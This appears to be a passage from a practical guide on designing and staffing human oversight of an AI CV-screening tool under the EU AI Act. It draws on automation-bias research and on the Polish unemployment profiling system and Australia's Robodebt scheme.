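Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule would apply to a stadium that lawfully compared visitors' faces with a list of banned fans, but it does not apply to the retailer's ranking tool.

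The two checks need to be independent. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm about one in a hundred. But if the second reviewer can see the first one's answer, or a blurred photograph misleads them both, the figure could be much closer to one in ten. The software should therefore hide each reviewer's answer from the other and block any action until both have answered.

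EU or national lawmakers can lift the double-check requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. This exception is uncomfortable because a false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty.

### Referring uncertain cases to a person

A referral rule sends some outputs to a person before they take effect. The EDPS warns that a system may detect high uncertainty and still carry on unless its designers give it an explicit way to hand the case to a person.

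Suppose the ranking tool gives scores from 0 to 100 and recommends "shortlist" at 60 or above. On an ordinary day it shortlists 100 applicants and proposes to reject 400, of whom 20 are suitable. The consultancy runs it on past applications that recruiters have assessed without seeing the scores, and finds most of the mistakes just below the cut-off:

| Score | Proposed rejections a day | Suitable applicants among them |
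|---|---|---|
| 40 to 59 | 120 | 15 |
| 0 to 39 | 280 | 5 |

The rule could then work like this:

1. The tool checks whether it has read the whole application.
2. It calculates the score.
3. If the score is between 40 and 59, it holds the rejection and places the application in a recruiter's queue.
4. The recruiter reads the application and decides.
5. If nobody decides within two working days, the tool alerts the head of recruitment. It never sends a rejection because nobody has acted.

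Reviewing the 120 applications at five minutes each would take ten of the two recruiters' 15 hours. If they instead reviewed 120 of the 400 rejections chosen at random, they would see about six of the 20 mistakes rather than 15.

A score far from the cut-off can still be wrong, because a parsing error can lower a good applicant's score to 20. The tool should also refer applications that it could not read fully, that involve a long career break, or whose dates conflict with the application form. The recruiters can review 60 of these in their other five hours.

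The threshold also has to fit the number of staff. If applications double before Christmas, the same rule produces 240 referrals a day, which take 20 hours to read, and two recruiters fall five hours further behind every day. Narrowing the band to 50–59 would shorten the queue, but more mistakes would get through unread.

Even on an ordinary day, up to 280 rejections would go out without human review. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, these are probably "solely" automated decisions, which the retailer may make only on limited grounds. They would also go against AESIA's usual recommendation that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. With three recruiters, the retailer could instead have every rejection reviewed and use the threshold to decide how long each review takes. Spending five minutes on each referred application and two on each of the other rejections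 would take 19 hours and 20 minutes of the 22 and a half hours available. The consultancy should test whether two minutes is enough for an apparently clear case.

### Evidence before the recommendation

A recruiter who sees a screening tool's "reject" recommendation before she opens the CV may read the CV looking for reasons to agree. The tool can show her the original CV and the job requirements first, and have her record a provisional choice. After that, it shows her the score, the recommendation and the passages they are based on. She then makes her final decision, and the tool stores both choices.

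Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several designs of this kind in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), including one in which people decided before they saw the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. A consultancy that picks the screen that recruiters like best may therefore pick one that does less to keep them from relying on wrong suggestions.

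The tool should also record why a recruiter overrides a recommendation. It could require one click from a short list whether the recruiter approves or overrides, so that approving is not quicker. The list could include "CV misread", "relevant experience missed" and "agree after reading the CV", with space for a comment. Somebody must then use the answers. Reports of misread CVs should go on the consultancy's fault list, and repeated overrides involving career breaks should go to the analyst who compares results between groups.

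### A stop that the client can afford to use

Article 14(4) requires a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". Abruptly halting an insulin pump could be dangerous. For the ranking tool, a safe state means that no more rejections go out, every unfinished application stays in the queue, and recruiters can still open the CVs. Switching off the model is not enough if 200 rejections are still waiting in the email system.

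AESIA recommends a mechanism for immediate deactivation together with a business continuity plan. The retailer needs the plan because, without the tool, two recruiters can read only 180 of the 500 applications that arrive each day. The backlog grows by 320 a day and reaches 1,600 after a working week. A head of recruitment without a plan for this will hesitate to turn the tool off, even when she has good reason to do so.

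The retailer could prepare by training store managers to read applications for their own shops, or by closing each vacancy after a fixed number of applications. The consultancy should provide a list of applicants that works without the model, sorted by order of arrival rather than by last score. It should also let the retailer pause parts of the tool separately, such as the rejection emails or the scores for one type of job, so that a local fault does not force the retailer to stop using the whole tool.

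The plan should also name who may restart the tool and what they must check first. If the fault began ten days before anyone noticed, the retailer has to find and review the applicants it rejected during that time.

### Logs that let someone reconstruct a decision

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. To reconstruct one rejection, the retailer needs to know:

- what the applicant sent and what the parser extracted from it
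- which versions of the parser, the model and the cut-off score the tool used
- the score, the recommendation and what appeared on the recruiter's screen
- who opened the application, when, and for how long
- the recruiter's provisional and final choices, with her reason
- when the email went out

AESIA recommends recording both the action the system proposed or carried out and the one the person finally took. The tool also has to save the score, because running the application again later may give a different result, particularly if the tool relies on another company's language model that has since changed.

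Before handover, the consultancy can pick ten rejections from the trial period and ask someone who did not build the tool to explain each one from the logs alone. If that person can't tell whether the recruiter saw the complete CV, the logs are inadequate. The logs contain personal data about applicants and recruiters, so the retailer also needs limits on who can read them and how long it keeps them. Reading times can show that a review was impossibly short, but a long reading time doesn't prove that a review was careful, because the recruiter may have left the file open while away.

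### What the instructions for use must tell the overseer

Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers clear instructions for use. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures, and must help deployers interpret its output. Where appropriate, they must also cover how the system performs for specific groups of people.

A single accuracy figure can mislead the overseer. Suppose 100 of the day's 500 applicants are suitable. The tool shortlists 80 of them, along with 20 unsuitable applicants, and rejects the other 380 unsuitable ones. The consultancy can truthfully claim 92% accuracy, yet the tool rejects one suitable applicant in five. A tool that rejected everyone would be 80% accurate, because 400 of the 500 applicants are unsuitable.

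The instructions should therefore state how many suitable applicants the tool rejects, and break the figure down by group. A test covering 20 such days might give these results:

| Suitable applicants | Number tested | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| With a career break | 340 | 35% |
| Without a career break | 1,660 | 17% |
| All | 2,000 | 20% |

The number of people tested matters because a rate based on 15 could change considerably with the next few applicants. If the consultancy has no figures for a group, such as applicants with foreign qualifications, it should say so.

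The recruiter also needs to know when to distrust a score. The instructions could tell her to disregard it if the CV has two columns, the parser has missed a job, the applicant has had a long career break, or the vacancy is not for shop work. They should explain that scores of 58 and 61 are practically the same, even though the tool recommends "reject" for one and "shortlist" for the other.

These warnings should appear on the screen beside the applications they concern, as well as in the manual. The consultancy can test them by giving a new recruiter the instructions and ten applications and asking which scores she would not trust.

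### Do explanations help?

Suppliers often offer explanations as proof that people can oversee a system. AESIA recommends several kinds, including counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the result. For example, a tool might show that an applicant would have scored 64 instead of 55 with one more year of till work. But the EDPS warns that explanations tend to clarify routine decisions and may not reveal when a system faces a case it cannot handle, and that a coherent explanation can make a flawed result look sound.

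A 2021 experiment described by the EDPS supports this warning. In it, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. Some cases came with a recommendation from a machine-learning system and an explanation. When the recommendation was wrong and the explanation was limited but easy to understand, the clinicians chose the right treatment significantly less often.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, later found a similar problem with language models. In its experiment, 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, whether or not the answers were correct. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Neither experiment involved recruiters, and a judgment about an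 applicant is harder to check than a factual answer. But both suggest that an explanation should help the recruiter check the output, and that one that merely sounds convincing can do harm.

For the ranking tool, "limited customer experience" is a weak explanation. It is more useful with a link to the jobs that the parser found, because the recruiter can then notice a missing job. A language model can write a fluent reason that has little to do with how the tool reached the score, so the consultancy should not present such reasons as the actual cause.

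The scoring method limits how well the tool's results can be explained. According to Punzi and colleagues, older systems that count weighted keywords are comparatively transparent but poor at capturing meaning. A recruiter could see that such a system found no match for "cashier" and notice that the applicant had written "till work" instead. Systems that compare vectors or use a language model to produce a score can detect that the two phrases are related, but they are harder to audit.

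Gaube and colleagues (2026) say only that explainability and information about uncertainty "may be prerequisites" for effective oversight. The consultancy can test whether explanations help in its own tool by giving one group of recruiters the recommendation and the CV, and a second group the same material plus an explanation, with the same planted errors for both. It should keep the explanation only if the second group corrects more wrong recommendations without changing more correct ones.

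### Official guidance and technical standards

AESIA's non-binding guide, last revised on 10 December 2025, came out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies and authorities try out the AI Act's requirements together. The guide applies each measure to two fictional systems, an insulin pump and a tool for granting welfare aid.

The guide uses "human on the loop" for people who review an action after the system has carried it out. AESIA does not particularly recommend this kind of review for high-risk systems, because the harm may be hard to reverse. Baum and Laux use the term more broadly, to include someone who can veto an output in advance, so a client who puts the phrase in a specification should define it. The guide sets no minimum time for a review.

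The guide and VDE's article both refer to a single coming European standard, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight ("prEN" marks a draft). The standards bodies have since divided it into three parts:

- Part 1 now covers only logging. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the draft that went out for comment in May 2026.
- Part 2 covers transparency, as StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* records.
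- Part 3 covers human oversight. The German standards body published the draft as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) in August and took comments until 7 October 2026.

The draft of Part 3 is more specific than Article 14. It has separate clauses on how quickly people must react, what happens when they are overloaded, and how to test for automation bias. It treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as three separate functions, and it limits how much risk a provider may leave to the deployer's measures. For remote biometric identification, it covers technical barriers against unreviewed matches and ways to keep the reviewers independent.

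The European standards bodies may save time by skipping the final vote on a draft that gets a positive result at the comment stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says they would then address the comments in the next version. The first published standard on oversight could therefore contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

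The international standard ISO/IEC 42105 will offer guidance on human oversight of AI systems. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists it as a draft open for comment in Germany until 16 February 2026. Another international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers logging and had reached its final draft by June 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026).

A specification that requires "compliance with EN 18229-3" refers to a text that may still change. Until the final version appears, the consultancy and the retailer can use the draft as a checklist and write their own tests and pass marks into the specification.

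## Preparing the client's staff to oversee the system

The consultancy can build good override controls, but the retailer decides who uses them, how many hours those people get and whether managers accept their decisions. Article 26 of the AI Act makes the retailer, as the deployer, responsible for these arrangements from December 2027.

### What Article 26 requires

The European Commission's *Article 26* obliges a deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It does not define these terms. At the retailer, a competent recruiter can judge from an application whether someone would suit the job. Training means she has practised on the tool's typical mistakes, and authority means she can change "reject" to "shortlist" without asking anyone. Support includes enough hours, a colleague to consult and a manager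 who backs her. A recruiter with 20 years' experience still needs the training, because she may not suspect that the parser has dropped half a CV.

Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. The retailer may spread the reading across its shops, hire temporary staff before Christmas or pay an agency. It must also follow the instructions for use, so it may not drop a measure because of the expense. If those instructions require at least three minutes for each proposed rejection, the retailer can choose who does the reading but must provide enough staff time. Article 26 itself does not set a minimum time or a number of staff.

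Once the tool is running, the retailer must monitor it as the instructions describe and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them. Two kinds of discovery require a faster response:

- If the retailer has reason to think that the tool, used as instructed, may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the tool. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.
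- If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination against women with career breaks could qualify.

The recruiter who notices a problem will rarely be able to suspend the tool, so before launch the retailer needs a way for recruiters to reach someone who can.

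### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has four things: an available action that would avert the risk, enough knowledge to choose it, the ability to carry it out and the will to do so. They reach these conditions by asking what a person needs to reduce risk, which they take to be the purpose of oversight. Because the argument is conceptual and the conditions come in degrees, it does not establish how much of each a particular job requires.

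| Condition | Meaning | What the supplier can provide | What only the client can provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can change the system or its effects | Override and stop controls that work | Managers who let her changes stand |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation to see the risk and choose a remedy | The full CV, the known faults and the meaning of the score | Time to read, and people who know the job |
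| Self-control | She can decide on an action and follow through | A manageable queue and screens that do not tire her | Breaks, sensible shifts and varied work |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due weight | Very little, beyond leaving speed rankings off the dashboard | Targets and a culture that reward careful work |

The EDPS describes the third condition as the freedom to override. Sterz and colleagues mean something closer to self-control, which an overseer can lose through exhaustion or through work so dull that her mind wanders. They would treat a ban on overrides as a loss of causal power. If the retailer's managers routinely cancel her changes, the override button is what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", which only seems to make a difference. The supplier cannot guarantee any of the four conditions, because the client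 can make even a perfectly designed control ineffective.

Intentions are the hardest condition to arrange, because even an honest recruiter may have two jobs that conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the tool. If the only remedy is to invite extra people who look less suitable on paper, she cannot do both. The EU's Joint Research Centre found signs of this conflict in experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The EDPS reports that participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair system than from an unfair one, and tended to put the company's interests above fairness. The retailer should therefore state in writing that an extra interview after an override does not count against a recruiter's results.

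Job design can help with both self-control and intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and theories of work design, recommends stimulating tasks and autonomy. For the retailer, this could mean having recruiters review for two hours at a time before switching to interviews, and giving them a monthly report on how the applicants they rescued from rejection have done in the job. The retailer would have to test whether such changes lead recruiters to find more errors.

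### How many overseers the retailer needs

Suppose a recruiter needs five minutes to read an application and decide, and one more to record her reason. At six minutes each, 500 applications a day take 50 hours. If each recruiter works 7.5 hours a day, the retailer needs 6.7 recruiters, rounded up to seven.

Seven recruiters have only 21 minutes each left for breaks and questions. If one is ill, 50 applications are still unread that evening. If the retailer receives applications on 250 days a year and each recruiter works 220 of those days, it has to employ eight.

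With two overseers, each application gets 108 seconds. In that time, a recruiter might check whether the tool has read the CV correctly, but she could hardly weigh the applicant's experience as well.

The number of overseers is the number of cases referred to them, multiplied by the minutes per case and divided by 450. The retailer can change the result in three ways:

- **More staff.** Seven overseers can read everything, but the tool then saves almost no reading time. It is worth buying only if it improves the decisions or puts urgent applications first.
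- **Fewer cases referred.** Two overseers can review 150 applications a day, or 30% of the total. Nobody reads the other 350, so Article 22 of the GDPR probably restricts any rejections among them.
- **No deployment.** This is the right choice if the retailer will not pay for enough reviewers and cannot lawfully or safely leave the remaining decisions to the tool. The same two recruiters still face 500 applications, however, so it must also close vacancies earlier or accept slower hiring.

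The minutes per case are the least certain figure, so the consultancy should measure them with the retailer's own recruiters. At 500 applications a day, one extra minute per application adds more than eight hours of work, which is over one full-time job.

### Poland: counsellors could override, but rarely did

In 2014 Poland's public employment service began sorting unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Software calculated the profile from 24 items. Eight came from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the rest during an interview. The system put about a third of people in the third profile, which was for those it rated furthest from finding work. Job centres had little to offer most of them. They had no right to appeal against the result.

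Counsellors could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Nearly half of the counsellors (49.3%) had used the option at least once, so many of them knew it existed.

Several features of the job discouraged counsellors from changing a profile. They had to type a justification for a change, but not for accepting the result. The software displayed a reminder that it recorded every change, and the ministry could inspect those records. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared trouble from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides, and counsellors had no clear guidelines on when to make one.

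Counsellors also had very little time. In 2014 there were, on average, 234 unemployed people per counsellor. Interviews that December lasted an average of 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's calculation. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. The reform had given counsellors this extra work without giving the job centres more staff.

AlgorithmWatch reports that 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that counsellors were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to correct it openly, and that some worked around it instead. The low override rate therefore may not mean that counsellors trusted the software too much.

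They could do this because they chose how to enter the answers. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, for instance, so one counsellor selected "too much competition" when an applicant's main problem was the lack of an address. Others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the software calculated. Human judgement therefore influenced more results than the 0.58% suggests, though not always to the unemployed person's benefit. These judgements were not recorded as overrides, so nobody could check them or use them to improve the system.

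*How context matters* (2025), a later study of the same system, groups the influences on counsellors into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, whereas earlier research had concentrated on people's cognitive limits. A better screen or a course on automation bias would have dealt with only part of the problem in Poland, because much of it came from workloads and what managers tolerated. The country's audit office found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory, the Constitutional Court ruled against its legal basis in 2018, and the government decided to abolish the profiling by December 2019.

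### Robodebt: targets rewarded volume

Australia's Robodebt scheme spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and compared this average with the income she had reported each fortnight. Any payslip could have shown that this method was wrong. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then claimed benefits for six months and correctly reported no income. Her average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation suggests that she concealed A$1,000 in every fortnight she claimed benefits.

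Before Robodebt, such a mismatch prompted an investigation. An officer examined the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required employers to supply details. The department reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way. According to the Royal Commission's account, which Self-Employed Australia reprints, under the new scheme the department instead gave people an income figure and expected them to disprove it. If they could not, it raised a debt automatically, in some cases with a 10% penalty.

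By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. Each week it sent about as many notices as the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year. The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the inquiry by APRA, a government body. The scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, as The New Daily reported in 2023, and led to a settlement of A$1.2 billion.

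One employee told the Royal Commission that he and his colleagues saw early on that the robodebt scheme calculated incomes from invalid assumptions. Managers replied that their role was to carry out the policy, not question it. He also described a spreadsheet that ranked officers by the calls they made and the debts they raised. Macdonald (2023) reports in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that other public servants felt silenced when they raised concerns, and that some left the service.

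The EDPS presents Robodebt as a failure of intentions, because staff had the power and understanding to override the notices but their targets encouraged volume. The testimony suggests that staff also lacked authority. An employee who objects and is told that objecting is not his job has the right intentions but little power to act on them. These accounts do not show how many staff objected. But hiring more reviewers and telling them to work faster could not have fixed a faulty calculation method, so someone who heard the objections needed the power to suspend it.

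### What the supplier should hand over

The consultancy knows how the tool fails, so it should supply the practice material. A useful set would contain 40 anonymised old applications, with the tool wrong on 20 and right on 20. The errors should cover known faults, such as misreading layouts and undervaluing career breaks. Without the correct results, recruiters might learn to override everything. The consultancy can say what the parser missed but not who would make a good shop assistant, so the retailer's experienced recruiters should agree on the answers before training starts.

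The EDPS recommends including examples of failure in training because research has shown that direct exposure to them can reduce automation bias. Sterz and colleagues agree that this can help, but describe the overall evidence on measures such as training as inconsistent. Training should also cover the purpose of the review, which for this tool is mainly to find suitable applicants among those rejected. Recruiters also need written criteria, since two sensible people can disagree about whether café work prepares someone for a shop job.

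The consultancy and the retailer should write the escalation path together, as in this example:

| What somebody notices | Who decides | What that person may do | Who else must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong "reject" | The recruiter | Shortlist the applicant | Nobody, but she records a reason |
| Five misread CVs with the same layout in one day | The head of recruitment | Hold every rejection with that layout | The consultancy's support engineer, the same day |
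| Women's shortlisting rate falls well below men's | The head of recruitment, with an analyst's advice | Suspend the score | The consultancy, and the authority if Article 26 requires it |
| A manager tells recruiters to stop overriding | A compliance officer outside recruitment | Cancel the order and reopen the affected cases | The director responsible for the tool |

Each role, including those at the consultancy, needs a named person, a deputy and a telephone number. The arrangement in the last row addresses the pressure that staff faced in Poland and Australia. It works only if the compliance officer does not report to the head of recruitment.

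### Finding out that the client is not ready

A client may be less ready to oversee a system than it believes. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, Sharma draws on readiness checks at about a dozen organisations. When asked about human oversight, their teams tended to point to an organisation chart. Sharma looks instead for a named reviewer, the reviewer's decision authority, the event that triggers intervention and the escalation route. When he asks who would suspend a system and at what threshold, often nobody answers. His evidence comes from his own consulting practice, not a survey, but a supplier can put the same questions to its client in an hour.

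The consultancy should also ask for documents that the retailer did not write for the project. The rota for the second week of December shows whether any reviewers are scheduled, and the recruitment team's targets and bonus rules show whether anyone loses money by reading slowly. The consultancy can also ask recruiters, without their manager present, what happened the last time they disagreed with a shortlist. If nobody can remember disagreeing, the retailer has no evidence yet that its staff will disagree with a machine.

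The consultancy can test the rest of the preparation with a rehearsal. The retailer's assigned recruiters handle a full day's worth of old applications, with the usual telephone calls and interruptions, while the consultancy records how long they spend on each application and how many remain at closing time. If two recruiters finish all 500, they have not passed, because they cannot have spent six minutes on each. During the day, the consultancy should also report a made-up serious fault and time how long it takes for someone with the authority to suspend the tool to do so. If the tool sends rejections at weekends, the consultancy should repeat this test then.

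The consultancy should agree on the pass marks with the retailer before the rehearsal and have somebody outside its sales team judge the outcome. If the retailer fails for lack of staff, they can limit the launch to a few shops whose applications the recruiters can read in full. If it fails because managers will not accept overrides, a smaller launch would not fix the problem, and the consultancy should not switch the tool on until managers accept them.

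## How well overseers catch errors, and how to measure it

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 5% of them are wrong. The retailer's recruiters review all of them, correcting 40% of the wrong ones (their catch rate) and wrongly changing 3% of the correct ones (their false override rate). On average, they fix 20 of the 50 errors but introduce 28.5 new ones among the 950 correct recommendations. At five minutes per application, the review takes about 83 hours and raises the number of errors from 50 to 58.5.

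### When review reduces errors

Call the error rate *e*, the catch rate *c* and the false override rate *f*. For each recommendation, review removes *ec* errors on average and adds (1 − *e*)*f*. It reduces the total only if

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*

In the example, the left side is 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 and the right side is 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0285, so the review adds more errors than it removes. If the recruiters had more time and better training, they might catch 70% of the errors and wrongly change only 1% of the correct recommendations. They would leave 15 of the tool's 50 errors and add 9.5, for a total of 24.5, about half as many as the tool made.

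In other words, more than half of the overrides must be right. In the first case, 20 of 48.5 overrides (41%) are right, and in the second, 35 of 44.5 (79%). A retailer can check this by re-examining its overrides, even if it doesn't know how many errors the tool makes.

The condition becomes harder to meet as the tool improves. If the tool's error rate falls to 1%, the better-trained recruiters correct seven of its ten errors but wrongly change 9.9 correct recommendations, which leaves 12.9 errors instead of ten. A client that buys a more accurate model and keeps the same review may get worse decisions than the model would make alone.

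One remedy is the referral rule that sends recruiters only the 120 proposed rejections with scores between 40 and 59, which contain 15 of the day's 20 errors. If recruiters catch 40% of errors and wrongly override 3% of correct rejections, they would end up with about 23 errors after reviewing all 400 rejections, but about 17 after reviewing only the 120. The law may still require someone to read the other 280.

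The formula gives every error the same weight, although a wrong rejection usually does more harm than a wasted interview. If all 1,000 recommendations in the first example were rejections, and the retailer considers a wrong rejection three times as bad as a wasted interview, the review reduces the harm from 150 units to 118.5 and is worth having. The retailer should set this weight in the impact assessment, because anyone who chooses it after seeing the results can justify almost any review.

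### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Automation bias means overlooking problems that a system did not flag, or following its advice when that advice is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A supplier therefore cannot expect a client's recruiters to catch the same share of errors as the participants in someone else's experiment.

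The experiment that people cite most readily is from medicine. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each to a standard category, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. In the first ten cases the suggestion was always right, which gave the product credibility. In the next 40 it was wrong 12 times. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives these results:

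| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is in effect a catch rate, and even the most experienced group corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. The middle column implies that every group also departed from nearly a fifth of the right ones. With 30% of suggestions wrong, only the very experienced radiologists would have had a lower error rate than the suggestions, at about 29%. This calculation is rough because the radiologists chose among several categories and a near miss counts as an error. The product was also imaginary, and users might soon stop trusting a real one that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

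A later experiment suggests that errors get through partly because overseers look less closely when the AI gives no warning. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave none. Eye tracking showed that they looked at those images less. Recruiters using a ranking tool could likewise spend less time on applications without a warning, so a list of known weak spots may make them less careful with everything that is not on it.

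### The Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested the same question in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025).

The study began with 528 members of the public, who played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, to represent job performance. They also received a sum of money, which was tripled, and decided how much to pay back, to represent loan repayment. The researchers trained two kinds of model on the results. Both used each applicant's age, education, income and interview score. The "generic" AI also used gender and nationality, which the "fair" AI left out.

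Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with advice from the generic AI, the fair AI or neither. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no measurable difference, because participants followed the two AIs equally often. They did not follow either of them much. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, which is little better than tossing a coin. Their results were correspondingly poor:

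| Hiring task | Generic AI | Fair AI | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums completed by the applicants whom participants chose | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| Sums completed by the applicants whom the AI recommended | 64.8 | 61.2 | – |

The lending results had the same pattern. Participants constantly overrode the advice and chose no better than people who had none. In their conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. How much better participants would have chosen by following the advice is less certain, because the researchers had no separate test set. The models had learned from the same group of people they then recommended, so they might do worse with new applicants.

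Overriding did not remove discrimination either. The generic AI favoured men and Germans, and it moved participants' choices in that direction. Italians became less likely to be chosen. The accounts conflict on women. The conference paper describes discrimination against them, but the detailed results in the 2025 report describe only a weaker preference for women than participants had without AI. Participants overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, such as favouring applicants of their own nationality.

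The participants could not describe their own behaviour accurately. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it, and participants rated the two AIs as similarly fair. A survey that asks recruiters whether they think critically about the tool therefore provides almost no evidence of oversight.

### When the advice comes from a language model

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found much stronger compliance in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They gave 528 people job descriptions, the CVs of five candidates, and simulated recommendations from a racially biased language model. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the candidates were two white men, two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and one unqualified man included to disguise the experiment's purpose.

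HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. They followed a moderately biased AI, and chose a severely biased one's preferred candidates about 90% of the time. In some conditions, the bias affected even people who thought the recommendations were poor.

One plausible reason for the difference between 90% here and 55% in the European experiment is that Wilson's participants had little reason to prefer any of the four qualified candidates, so they went with the AI's opinion. The European professionals saw a grade for each characteristic and often had firm preferences. In Wilson's experiment, no single choice among the qualified candidates was obviously a mistake. The discrimination was visible only across hundreds of choices, so a recruiter looking at one application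 could not detect it.

Most other experiments on checking language models involve doctors, and the results are mixed:

- In a randomised trial with written cases, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. A later trial found a modest gain. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* summarises both.
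- *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. When the model's answers were biased, most of the benefit disappeared, and asking the model to reason further did not restore it.
- In a simulation with 223 health professionals, correct AI advice greatly increased the chance of a right decision, while wrong advice pushed accuracy below what people managed unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which reports this, adds that people defer more when an output is harder to check.
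- A trial in real clinics was more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help differed systematically from the notes of those who did not. They were almost indistinguishable, so the doctors had probably not copied the chatbot. The comparison does not reveal what they did when it was wrong.

How easily an output can be checked matters most for the retailer. A recruiter can compare a parsed CV with the original in a minute and see that three years of shop work are missing. She has no comparable way to check a language model's statement that an applicant "shows limited initiative", so she will probably agree with it more often than she should.

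### When people and systems do better together

The less experienced doctors did better with a model than without one, but that is a lower standard than doing better than both the person and the model alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person and the AI working separately. The combination tended to do better than either alone where people were better than the AI at the task. This is to be expected, since someone who is better than the tool is more likely to recognise its errors and less likely to spoil its good answers.

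How the work is divided can matter as much as who does it. In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with about 106,000 women, software sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* (2025) that this approach found 29% more cancers than ordinary double reading, with 44% less reading. The trial did not test the software alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on it. But the evidence comes from actual care, and a retailer could copy the design by having one person read every application and a second person read the doubtful ones.

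### Does an oversight rule make bad systems acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. He says the policies make matters worse by legitimising faulty or controversial systems without fixing them. Officials feel safe adopting a system they might otherwise have refused, and when it causes harm, the agency and its vendor can blame the person who was supposed to prevent it.

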